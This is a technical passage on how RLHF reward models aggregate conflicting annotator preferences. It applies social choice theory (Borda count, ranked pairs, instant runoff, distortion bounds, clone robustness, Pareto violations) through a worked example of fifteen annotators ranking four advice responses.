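A model can also represent disagreement without information about individual users. Halpern and colleagues describe a small set of reward models fitted so that their combined choices match the annotators' pairwise preferences. About 53% of the set, by weight, would score A above C. The developer can then train a policy on each reward model and sample among the policies, or let the user choose one.

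Personalisation may also serve people's habits at the expense of their interests. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think, and they note calls to limit it. If the model has learned that the user likes firm recommendations, it will tell her what to do about her colleague and may never mention the alternatives in C.

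## What a ranking says and what it leaves out

Seven of the fifteen annotators prefer C to A. A developer who trains her model to give A may owe those seven something, depending on why she asked them. If she asked them as voters, each has a claim on how the model behaves. If she only wanted to measure how good the responses are, each ballot is an estimate of that, and an annotator loses nothing when their estimate turns out to be wrong.

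A ranking also omits two facts that matter on either view: which responses the annotator finds acceptable, and how much they care about the difference between one place and the next.

### Voters or instruments

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares voting with preference modelling, which means learning scores from human comparisons.

| | Voting | Preference modelling |
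|---|---|---|
| **Options** | A fixed list | Samples from endless possible prompts and responses |
| **Input** | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every option | Annotators, not always representative, who each compare a few responses |
| **Output** | One winner or several | A score for any response, including new ones |
| **Test of success** | Properties of the rule, or how well the outcome serves the voters | Performance across all possible prompts and responses |

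Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF researchers have focused almost entirely on extending labels to new responses rather than on combining labels that conflict. This focus is reasonable only if annotators don't really disagree.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should borrow from social choice theory for both fairness and accuracy. A principled method would take account of more people's input, and more people would probably accept the result. It should also give better answers to factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. This last argument treats annotators as a means to better answers, so a developer can use a voting method without believing that annotators are entitled to a say in the outcome.

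Her view of annotators makes more difference to whom she recruits and how she weights them. If she sees them as instruments, they should be accurate, so for questions about tax law she would hire tax lawyers and give less weight to those who are often wrong. If she sees them as voters, they should be a cross-section of the people the model will affect, and she would give someone who often disagrees with the others the same weight as anyone else.

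### Hired annotators and the people they stand in for

Paid contractors don't fit either description well. They follow the developer's instructions, so their ballots may not show what they would want for themselves. If they are instructed to favour responses that ask before advising, a careful contractor will rank B first even if she finds such questions irritating. When contractors disagree, the instructions may be unclear, in which case rewriting them would help more than changing the voting rule.

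The people with a claim on the outcome are then the users and anyone else the model affects. Conitzer and colleagues call them stakeholders and suggest choosing annotators to represent them, by the methods organisers use to select members of citizens' assemblies. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. For much of the published work, researchers have instead recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI.

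An unrepresentative panel can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the five annotators who rank the clarifying question last resemble users who are upset when they write, and such users send 60% of prompts like this one. These annotators cast only a third of the ballots. If the developer weights the ballots to match the users' share of prompts, C gets 52% of first places. It then wins the rank-by-rank count, beats every rival head to head and keeps the highest Borda score, so three methods that had picked three different winners now agree. They agree on C whenever this group's ballots carry more than half of the total weight. But the developer would need to know these users' true share of prompts, and five people are a small sample of them.

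Annotators may also misreport their preferences. Dai and Fleisig consider deliberate manipulation a less pressing problem for a reward model than for an election, because there are so many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule, not a single winner. They suspect that misreporting more often comes from poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases. However, a reward model extends what it learns to similar responses, so people who always ranked clarifying questions last could lower the scores of such questions on every prompt.

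Shared biases are especially harmful if the developer treats annotators as instruments, because adding annotators can make the result worse. In the earlier example of two summaries, each annotator had a 60% chance of picking the accurate one, and a majority of 101 annotators was almost always right. If the faulty summary is longer and a preference for longer text cuts each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

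### When repeated rankings separate error from taste

If 60% of annotators pick a short summary over a long one, everyone might lean slightly towards the short one, or 60% might always want a short summary and the rest always a long one. One label per annotator can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again can.

Let p be an annotator's own chance of picking the short summary. If the annotator's two choices are independent, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging over annotators gives the rate at which people agree with themselves, which we can compare with the rate at which two different people agree:

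self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p across annotators.

Suppose 60% of labels favor one of two responses. Everyone may have the same 60% chance of choosing it, or 60% of people may always choose it while the rest always choose the other. Two different people agree 52% of the time in both cases, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the same person labels the pair twice, the two labels agree 52% of the time in the first case, where the chance has zero variance across people, and 100% of the time in the second.

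Real annotators probably fall in between. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a self-agreement rate of 68%, which would give a variance of 0.08. The largest possible variance with a 60:40 split is 0.24, so about a third of the variation would come from lasting differences between people. But with only fifteen annotators, the self-agreement rate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the developer would have to pool results from many prompts. She would also have to wait long enough between rounds for people to forget their earlier answers.

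A language model used as an annotator can be inconsistent too. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, allowing ties and shuffling the responses each time. Only 8.4% of the top responses came top all five times. One model did all the ranking, so differences in taste between people can't explain the inconsistency.

Devine then trained a model on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings. In five of six languages, it did as well as or better than a model trained on all the prompts. He suggests that rankings are least stable when responses are close in quality, for example when three responses all say in different words that Paris is the capital of France. Dropping prompts with unstable rankings may improve training, but a developer looking for several acceptable responses could use them, because their responses may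 be equally good.

Repeating a comparison with the same annotator separates random error from stable preferences, but it can't show whether a stable preference is a mistake. An annotator who always picks the longer summary, even when it contains an error, gives consistent labels. To find such mistakes, the developer needs an independent check of the facts or the annotator's reasons.

### Where acceptable responses end

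An annotator who ranks the responses in the order C, B, A, D may find the first three acceptable, or only C. The ranking doesn't show where responses stop being acceptable, which is the annotator's *acceptability threshold*. The next table shows how many of the fifteen annotators would accept each response under different assumptions.

| What annotators accept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
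| Top choice only | 5 | 3 | **7** | 0 |
| Top two | 8 | **10** | 9 | 3 |
| Top three | **15** | 10 | **15** | 5 |
| Thresholds that favour A most | **15** | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Thresholds that favour B most | 5 | **10** | 7 | 0 |
| Thresholds that favour C most | 8 | 6 | **15** | 0 |

In the last three rows, each annotator has their own threshold. The thresholds favour A, for example, if every annotator accepts A and anything they rank above it, but nothing below it. A then gets fifteen acceptances and its nearest rivals get seven each, although nobody's ranking has changed. D can never get more acceptances than C, because nobody prefers D to C.

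The rank-by-rank count stops at second place and picks B, but annotators may find more or fewer than their top two responses acceptable. A developer who wants a widely acceptable response therefore has to ask annotators for more than a ranking.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest three tests for a form of feedback: people should find it natural to give, it should reveal their preferences and values, and developers should be able to train on it. Comments in a text box pass the first two, but developers can't train on them with current methods. Approval labels, grades and rankings with ties can pass all three, but they record different information. Suppose an annotator thinks A and C are equally good, B is just acceptable and D is unacceptable. A ranking with ties records that A and C are better than B, and that B is better than D. It doesn't record that B is acceptable and D isn't, as approval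 labels would.

| Format | The annotator's answer | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict ranking** | A, C, B, D | A and C are equal; B is acceptable and D isn't |
| **Ranking with ties** | A and C, then B, then D | B is acceptable and D isn't |
| **Approval labels** | A, B and C acceptable; D not | A and C are better than B |
| **Grades** | A and C good, B acceptable, D poor | How much better "good" is than "acceptable" |

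*Approval labels* record most directly whether a response is acceptable. They also show when every response is bad, whereas comparisons show only how good responses are relative to each other. Developers can already train on such labels. Raheja and Pochhi describe Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response. But annotators can still disagree. If they accept their top two responses, the training data would label B good ten times and bad five times. The labels also don't show which acceptable response is better, so a model might learn to give barely adequate answers.

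*Grades* show both the order and the threshold if one of the grades means "acceptable". The main difficulty is comparing annotators, because one person's "good" may be another's "excellent" and a strict annotator will grade every response lower. A developer can reduce this problem by describing each grade in terms of what the user would do, such as "I would use this answer as it is". Conitzer and colleagues also mention imprecise ratings, such as 7 to 9, which would suit an annotator who can't honestly give a single number.

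Allowing ties spares annotators from inventing an order, but a tie doesn't show whether either response is acceptable, because two terrible responses can tie as easily as two excellent ones. The usual convention, which Halpern and colleagues mention, is to count a tie as half a win for each response. Fifteen ties then give a score of 7.5 to 7.5, almost the same as an 8–7 split among 15 annotators. Developers should store ties separately so that they can still tell whether annotators judged the responses equal or disagreed about which was better.

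The simplest change is to keep the ranking, allow ties and ask annotators to draw a line below the last acceptable response. This adds one short question to their existing task.

### Strength of preference

Suppose eight annotators prefer response A to response C and seven prefer C to A. If the eight barely care while the seven care a great deal, C may be better on average. Majority rule doesn't account for strength of preference, and the Borda count captures it only roughly.

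Dai and Fleisig propose a version of Condorcet's condition for reward models, under which a response should score higher than another if the population's average preference for it is large enough. They describe this average as capturing majority preference, but it also depends on how strongly people prefer each response. If the eight value A one point more than C and the seven value C two points more than A, the average favours C by 0.4 points (six points over fifteen people). The condition would then rank C above A, the majority's choice.

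Comparisons carry some information about how strong a preference is, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if one person compared each pair many times, a Bradley–Terry fit would recover how much that person values each response, up to a constant. The constant adds the same amount to every response, so it doesn't change which has the highest average value. This method only works if choices are partly random, because an annotator who always picks the response she values more gives the same labels whether she cares a little or a lot.

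Developers usually have few labels per person. Suppose each annotator compares a sonnet with a free-verse poem once, and the votes split 50:50. Everyone may be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may love sonnets and half may hate them. Adding annotators wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both populations would still produce a 50:50 split.

Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both are worth 2 on average, but a developer who cares about the worse-off half would choose the first. She can't tell which response is which from one comparison per annotator.

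### Two comparisons or a choice among three

Asking each annotator for a second comparison helps the developer tell indifference from disagreement. Suppose each person sees two pairs, both with a sonnet and a free-verse poem. If everyone is indifferent, 25% will choose the sonnet twice, 25% will choose free verse twice and 50% will choose one of each. If half love sonnets and half hate them, nearly everyone will choose the same form twice. The developer must record which labels came from the same person, because each pair splits 50:50 in either case.

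Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out the whole mix of tastes in a population. The result depends on some further conditions and on the assumption that how much each person values a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as length or formality. The result no longer applies if the developer leaves out a feature on which people's tastes differ.

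Asking annotators to choose among three responses can reveal preferences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose X and Y are free-verse poems and Z is a sonnet. Half the annotators prefer Z to both X and Y, the other half prefer either X or Y to Z, and no one has a preference between X and Y.

| Question | Everyone is indifferent | Half prefer sonnets, half prefer free verse |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
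| X or Z | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Y or Z | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Best of X, Y and Z | 33% / 33% / 33% | 25% / 25% / 50% |

The sonnet gets half of the best-of-three choices because people who prefer free verse split theirs between X and Y. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, best-of-three choices reveal almost everything about the pattern of people's preferences.

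Response times have also been suggested as a possible clue to the strength of a preference, and they would require no extra effort from the annotator. But an annotator may choose quickly because they have a clear preference or because they didn't read the responses.

### How much a method can lose

If the labels don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another, a developer can still use *distortion* to describe how bad the result might be. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any allowed policy could give users to the average value they get from the trained policy. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, while 3 means that users might get only a third of the possible value.

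If people always choose the response they value more, distortion can be unlimited. Suppose the seven annotators who rank C first value it at 1 and the other responses at close to 0, while the other eight value every response at close to 0. A beats C 8–7, so a developer who follows majorities chooses a response that is nearly worthless to everyone. Gölz and colleagues note that in this classical setting, the Borda count and every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner have infinite distortion.

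They get more hopeful results by assuming that choices are partly random. Each person values each response between 0 and 1, and prefers response i to response j with probability

σ(η × (value of i − value of j)),

where η (eta) sets how reliably people choose what they value more and is the same for everyone. People who barely care now choose almost at random, so they can't produce a firm majority. The results concern one prompt with a fixed list of responses and an unlimited number of annotators.

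Some loss remains, because the logistic curve flattens out. Suppose η = 5 and one person in ten values X at 1 and Y at 0, while the other nine value X at 0 and Y at 0.044. Comparisons between X and Y then split 50:50, even though the average value of X is about 2.5 times that of Y. A strong preference can raise a person's chance of choosing X only from 50% to 99%, so the nine weak preferences for Y are enough to offset it.

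Gölz and colleagues extend this example to many responses, with one that a small minority loves and many others that everyone else slightly prefers. Every comparison splits evenly, so no method can do better than guess which response is the valuable one. They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)).

The bound is the steepness of the choice curve where people are indifferent, divided by its average steepness between gaps of 0 and 1. With more comparisons per person, the same bound applies to any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses all its head-to-head contests, where m is the number of responses.

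Nash learning matches this bound exactly. Its policy wins at least half the time against any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average value. Weak preferences can count for more than strong ones per unit of value, but only up to the factor in the formula. The highest average value is therefore at most that factor times the average value of the Nash learning policy.

With no limit on how far the policy moves, standard training puts all the probability on the Borda winner. The resulting policy's distortion is at most the square of the bound. When η is large, its distortion is at least about η, which is roughly twice the distortion of Nash learning.

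| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Standard training, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Both columns grow with η because more reliable choices carry less information about preference strength. Training annotators to be consistent reduces error but makes weak and strong preferences harder to tell apart.

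### When the policy must stay near the starting model

When training limits how far the policy can move, as it usually does, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy within that limit. The distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example of three responses. In the version for η = 10, almost everyone values a popular response at 1, a modest one at 0.1 and a niche one at 0. Two people in 10,000 value the niche response at 1 and the others at 0.

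If nearly all the comparisons involve the popular response, the reward model learns mainly how often the other two beat it. The niche response wins about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with it and the modest one about 2.2, so the niche response gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never gives the popular response, and the limit keeps it that way, training pushes the policy towards the niche response, even though its average value is about one five-hundredth of the modest one's.

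This requires the popular response to appear in the comparisons at least 21,000 times as often as either of the others, even though the starting model hardly ever gives it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They also analyse a version of standard training that caps extreme scores, and show that its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible when the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's.

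The case against standard training is therefore weaker if developers collect comparisons between the model's own responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It is stronger for data like OpenAssistant's, where people wrote the responses and the model might rarely produce anything similar.

All these bounds describe the worst case, so they don't show which method does better on ordinary prompts. They also assume that a value of 0.5 means the same for one person as for another. If these values aren't comparable between people, there is no meaningful average to maximise, and giving each person one vote is easier to defend.

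### Averages that hide a group

Low distortion doesn't mean every group does well. Suppose each of the fifteen annotators in the first poem example values their favourite poem at 1 and the others at 0. Always giving free verse yields an average value of 8/15, the highest any single policy can achieve, so its distortion is 1. Yet seven of the annotators get nothing they value.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups. Its method learns one policy whose mix of responses depends on which groups a user belongs to, and it needs only one comparison per person. In the limit of many comparisons, the policy meets the Nash learning bound for every group on a list chosen beforehand, even if the groups overlap. The bound compares each group's result with the best single mix for that group. If almost all members of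 a group share a favourite response, and the limit on training allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. It trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured the result on ratings kept out of training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The developer has to know each user's groups during both training and use, and the method can protect only the groups she listed.

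## Candidates sampled from a model

Every method described so far takes the list of candidate responses as given. These responses usually come from sampling a language model several times, so the list, unlike the list of candidates in an election, depends on how often the model produces each kind of answer.

Suppose when the user asks about the colleague who takes credit, the model recommends one course of action (A) 50% of the time, sets out options (C) 30% of the time, asks a clarifying question (B) 15% of the time and refers her to HR (D) 5% of the time. Four samples would include one response of each kind less than 3% of the time. About 69% of the time, they would include at least two differently worded versions of A. B would be missing slightly more than half the time, and no voting rule could then select it.

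Halpern and colleagues expect such near-duplicates because a language model's probability tends to concentrate on a few answers, each of which it can phrase in many ways. The number of versions of an answer on the ballot therefore reflects the sampling as much as what people prefer. Comparing near-duplicates also uses up labels. If three of four responses are versions of A, half of the six comparisons on each ballot are between those versions.

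### How the list changes the winner

We can change the list on the fifteen ballots in three ways without changing anyone's order of the remaining original responses:

- Remove D, which all fifteen annotators rank below C.
- Add a slightly worse copy of A, which every annotator ranks just below A.
- Add an equally good copy of B. Every annotator ranks the two versions next to each other, and the seven who rank B second split 4–3 over which version comes first.

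| List of candidates | Borda score | Rank-by-rank count | Ranked pairs | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original four** | C (31; A 28) | B (10; C 9, A 8) | A | A |
| **Without D** | A and C tie (16 each) | A (11; B 10, C 9) | A | A |
| **With a worse copy of A** | A (43; C 38) | A (8; B 7, C 7) | A | A |
| **With an equal copy of B** | C (40; A 36) | C (9; B 7, copy 6, A 5, D 3) | A | A |

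The Borda column also shows which response a standard reward model would score highest. Adding the worse copy of A gives A fifteen points, because A beats the copy on every ballot, while C gains only seven. If the copy were equally good, A would win about half of its comparisons with it and gain 7.5 points to C's seven, so A would need six such copies to draw level with C.

In the rank-by-rank count, B loses once a copy of it is added, because the two good clarifying questions split the second-place votes. Ten annotators still have a clarifying question in their top two, but neither version reaches a majority. The copy also pushes A down to third place on the three ballots that rank B first. C wins with the same nine votes that lost to B before.

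Ranked pairs picks A every time because A remains the Condorcet winner on all four lists.

Copies also affect some rules that keep several responses. Under random dictatorship, the two versions of B split B's three first-place rankings, so the model still asks a clarifying question 20% of the time. Under Kim and colleagues' proportional rule, each version has its own upper bound of six votes, so the share of clarifying questions rises from 29% to 44% if annotators divide about evenly between the versions.

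### Exact clones and near-clones

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) restates Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 definition, under which two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether any candidate outside the pair wins, and if the remaining clone wins whenever either of the two won before. Instant runoff and a refined version of ranked pairs pass this test, while the Borda count and counting only first places fail it.

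In the system Freedman (2026) describes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, a "jury" of reward models, each fitted to one person's preferences, ranks several responses to a request, and the user receives the winner by instant runoff. Freedman chose instant runoff because she expects similar responses to split the support of like-minded jurors under other rules.

The protection is limited because annotators rarely all rank two versions of a response next to each other. Suppose the developer adds a copy of A that eight of the fifteen annotators prefer to the original. Fourteen annotators rank the two together, but one of those who rank the responses ACDB puts C between them. The copy now beats A by 8–7, A beats C by 8–7, and C beats the copy by 8–7, so A is no longer a Condorcet winner. C can win under ranked pairs, depending on which of these equal majorities the method takes first.

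In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) proves that with four or more candidates, a near-clone can change the winner under both instant runoff and ranked pairs, however small the share of voters who separate the two in their rankings. In one of the paper's examples, a response wins under ranked pairs only because its near-clone is also on the ballot. The response loses to a rival by eight votes, but its near-clone beats that rival by twelve. With both on the ballot, the eight-vote defeat would close a cycle, so ranked pairs skips it. Without the near-clone, the defeat counts and the rival wins.

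The same paper measures how often this happens in 2,581 groups of five people. Each person ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's opinions. In 36.5% of the groups, all five people ranked some pair of statements next to each other, compared with 17.3% in simulations with random rankings. For pairs that only one person separated, removing either statement left the result intact 85% of the time under instant runoff, 83% under ranked pairs and 71% under the Borda count.

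These figures don't show how often two statements said the same thing, because people can rank very different responses next to each other. Thirteen of the fifteen annotators in the main example rank A and B next to each other, although one is a recommendation and the other a question. With four candidates, some pair must be adjacent on at least half the ballots, whatever the candidates are.

The results for losing statements in general are easier to interpret. Removing a single losing statement could change the Borda result in 22% of the groups, the instant runoff result in 10%, and the ranked pairs result in 5%. Close results are common with only five voters per group, so larger panels might be more stable.

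### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

A reward model needs a stricter form of protection than an election, because training uses all of its scores and not only the winner's. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define this protection with a measure of the distance between responses. Let s be the scores a method learns from a list of candidates, and let s′ be the scores it learns after the developer adds a new response x′. The method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever x′ is within ε of a response x already on the list,

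|s′(x) − s′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |s′(z) − s(z)| ≤ δ for every response z on the original list.

A new response close enough to an old one must therefore get almost the same score and leave all the other scores almost unchanged. The definition applies when the labels match the preferences of the whole population, so it doesn't cover changes caused by having too few labels.

Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test even when the new response is an exact copy. In the paper's example, three groups of annotators judge three responses, P, Q and R. P has a Borda score of 1.59, Q has 1.50 and R has 1.41, counting each response's comparison with itself as half a win. After the developer adds a copy of R, Q leads P by 2.14 to 2.04. The copy helps Q more because Q beats R 64% of the time, while P beats R only 45% of the time.

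Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting each candidate response. They treat every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A candidate's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so candidates with near neighbours get less weight than isolated ones.

For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and there are candidates at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a response 0.1 away from the third candidate, that candidate's weight drops to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

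The weighted loss is

−[sum over ordered pairs i, j of w(i) × w(j) × p(i over j) × log σ(s(i) − s(j))] + (λ/2) × [sum over i of w(i) × s(i)²],

where w(i) is the weight of response i, p(i over j) is the share of annotators who prefer i to j, and λ sets a penalty on large scores. Minimising it ranks responses by their weighted win rate, in which beating a rival counts in proportion to the rival's weight. When all the weights are equal, this is the standard method.

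Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones. Adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the loss, because it mostly takes weight from the response it resembles and annotators treat the two almost alike. The proof assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the value they place on responses changes only gradually with the distance between them, so two almost identical responses must split the vote almost evenly.

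The slightly worse copy of A breaks that assumption, since all fifteen annotators notice its small flaw and prefer the original. Suppose A and its copy each get half of A's old weight. C has 38.5 weighted wins, counting its comparison with itself as 7.5, and A has 39.25, so the copy still puts A first even with these weights. If annotators had split evenly between the two versions, A would have had 35.5 and C would have stayed ahead. The copy changes the winner only if at least fourteen of the fifteen annotators prefer the original, compared with eleven when no weights are used.

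The paper also tests the method on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses and simulated three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. When the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, the standard method's highest-scoring topic changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores stayed about the same. The researchers built the example to show the problem and note that it doesn't measure how common near-duplicates are in real datasets.

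### What counts as similar

The guarantee holds only for the measure of similarity the developer chose. In the Paris experiment, the researchers turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and measured the distance between embeddings.

An embedding may not reflect the differences annotators care about. "Talk to your colleague before you go to HR" and "Go to HR before you talk to your colleague" use the same words but give opposite advice. If their embeddings are close, the method will treat them as near-duplicates and reduce the weight of both. Two clarifying questions about different details may have embeddings that are far apart, even if an annotator who dislikes such questions would reject both for the same reason.

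The developer also has to decide which space to divide among the candidates. The Paris experiment used a high-dimensional cube, and the researchers report similar results with other choices. But many points in such a cube probably don't match anything a model would write. An odd response can get a large weight because nothing else is near it. On the fifteen ballots, nobody wants D, but giving it more weight would increase C's lead over A.

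### Which pairs annotators compare

The developer can produce the same effects by changing how often annotators see each candidate, without adding or removing any. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a rival drawn from the distribution used for comparisons. If one rival appears twice as often as another, beating it counts twice as much. A response's sampling frequency therefore works like its weight in the weighted loss.

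Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently, with frequencies a, b, c and d for A, B, C and D. On the fifteen ballots, the standard method then ranks A above C exactly when

(a + c)/2 > b + 3d.

If A and C each make up 40% of the draws, B 15% and D 5%, A comes first, but if D's share rises to 10% and C's falls to 35%, C comes first. The annotators have the same preferences in both cases, and the developer may not have chosen either set of frequencies.

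This formula no longer applies if the developer chooses which pairs to label, for example by asking for more labels on close contests. The scores then depend on the whole pattern of comparisons, as in the earlier example, where leaving out the labels for C against D put A first.

Extra labels on a pair make the estimate of the majority's preference more reliable but don't systematically change which response the majority prefers. A developer who follows head-to-head majorities can therefore spend more of her budget on pairs where the vote is close, provided she counts each pair's result once, however many labels it has.

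### Removing duplicates or varying the candidates

The simplest remedy for near-duplicates is to merge them before annotators see them. This saves labels and works well for exact copies. Merging near-duplicates requires a distance cut-off, however, and adding one response can then change the result abruptly. Suppose the developer merges all responses within 100 units of each other, and two responses are 101 units apart. A new response between them, two units from the first and 99 from the second, would cause all three to be merged. Merging therefore can't provide the guarantee that the weighted loss does.

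Merging also helps when each sampled response appears in only one comparison, as often happens in practice. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping responses with common features and treating each group as one candidate, which gives every candidate more comparisons. The developer has to assume that annotators care little about the differences within a group.

Removing duplicates leaves D in the set, because D isn't a copy of another response. Whether C leads A on Borda scores therefore still depends on D. Removing duplicates also can't add a clarifying question that the model never wrote.

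The developer could ask the model for deliberately different responses. Freedman prompts a language model for alternatives that vary along moral dimensions chosen in advance, and calls the question of how to define diversity an open problem. This assumes the developer already knows which differences matter. If her list of dimensions doesn't include whether to ask before advising, B may still be missing. She also gains more influence over the result, because each alternative she requests can change the Borda scores and the rank-by-rank count even if it can't win.

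Deliberate variety has another drawback for a reward model. The guarantee that Oko, Ulichney and colleagues proved for a version of standard training requires the compared responses to come from the starting model's own distribution. Responses written to special instructions don't meet this condition, and reweighting ordinary samples also moves the comparisons away from that distribution. A developer may have to choose between comparing what her model usually writes and covering everything it could reasonably write.

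Whatever list she uses, she can remove each losing response in turn and recount, which requires no new labels if she has complete rankings. On the fifteen ballots, A wins every time under ranked pairs and instant runoff. C wins under the Borda count unless she removes D, which makes C tie with A. The rank-by-rank count is the least stable. B wins with all four responses, but C wins if she removes A, and A wins if she removes either C or D.

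## Carrying the count over to responses nobody ranked

Unlike an election, which ends once officials have counted the ballots, a reward model is mostly used after training, to score prompts and responses that no annotator has seen. It can do this because it computes all its scores from the same parameters. Adjusting a parameter to fit one label therefore changes the scores of many other responses.

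If each response has its own free score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, standard training ranks responses by Borda score. This ranking can't reverse a unanimous preference, because a response that everyone prefers to another gets more Borda points on every ballot. The guarantee no longer holds when the scores depend on shared parameters.

### Rewards as weighted sums

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies a simple model with shared parameters, under the name *linear social choice*. A list of numbers, called features, describes each response, and its reward is a weighted sum:

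reward = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

Training adjusts only the weights, which are the same for every response. In a language model, the features would be the numbers the network computes from a prompt and response just before its last layer turns them into a score.

A score based on only a few features cannot produce most rankings. Suppose the only feature of the four responses about the colleague who takes credit is how firmly each tells her what to do, with A at 5, D at 2, C at 1 and B at 0. A positive weight ranks them ADCB, a negative weight ranks them BCDA, and no other strict ranking is possible. The weight that minimizes logistic loss on the fifteen ballots is about 0.03, so D scores higher than C even though all fifteen annotators prefer C.

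Three features would be enough to prevent this. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) show in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, barring coincidences such as three responses lying on a line. With three such features, the fit to the fifteen ballots gives the same scores as before and puts C first. But a real reward model uses one set of weights for tens of thousands of prompts, so it can easily have more responses to fit than features.

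### How training reverses a unanimous preference

The problem in the firmness example could come from a bad feature, since nobody ranked the responses by firmness. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* rules out this explanation by assuming that every annotator ranks responses by some weighted sum of the same features the reward model uses. The model could then reproduce any one annotator's ranking exactly.

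Even so, the paper proves that the best-fitting weights can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. This violates *Pareto optimality*, the condition that unanimous preferences should be respected. The theorem covers every convex loss that never falls as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, except in trivial cases where a tie has the lowest possible loss. This includes the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model. With the same ballots, the trained model also violates a majority condition, because it fails to reproduce the majority ranking even though some weights would.

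The proof uses six responses with two features each. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) points out that four responses are enough, as in this example. The features are length and warmth, both measured relative to response R. Ten of the fifteen annotators value a response at its length plus three times its warmth. The other five only want it to be short.

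| Response | Length | Warmth | Value to the ten | Value to the five | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.86 |
| **Q** | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.54 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **R′** | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

R′ is a slightly shorter and warmer version of R. All fifteen annotators prefer it, ten because of the warmth and five because of the length. Standard training gives length a weight of 0.32 and warmth a weight of 0.22, so R′ scores lower than R.

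The model ranks R′ above R only if its warmth weight is more than twice its length weight. The fifteen labels that compare R′ with R have little effect on this ratio, because the two responses are so similar that any moderate weights give them almost the same score, and the loss on each label stays close to 0.69. The other 75 labels compare responses that differ much more, and the weights that fit them best put more emphasis on length. The proof moves the copies closer to the originals until the unanimous labels have almost no effect on the weights.

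Very large weights could turn even a small difference between R′ and R into a clear gap, but Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement among annotators limits the size of the weights. Annotators split 10–5 on each of the other five pairs, so large weights would produce confident predictions that a third of the labels contradict. Comparisons between very different responses have the most influence on how training distributes the limited weight. An explicit limit on the weights can have the same effect as disagreement. In one of their examples, a single annotator ranks three responses, and the best weights of a fixed total size still reverse one of her preferences.

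The gap of 0.004 between R and R′ would hardly affect a trained policy, but the same weights can cause larger errors on responses that nobody ranked. Consider a new response S that is twice as long as P and has no warmth. The ten annotators value it at 4, below P's 5, and the five value it at −4, below P's −2. All fifteen would prefer P, but the reward model scores S at 1.27 and P at 0.86. With β = 10, training the policy would multiply the odds of S relative to P by about 60.

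### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such ballots exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It also assumes the features are fixed. Developers of large reward models usually train the features together with the weights, and such a model might learn a feature that separates R′ from R. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* describes its results as theoretical and doesn't test a language model.

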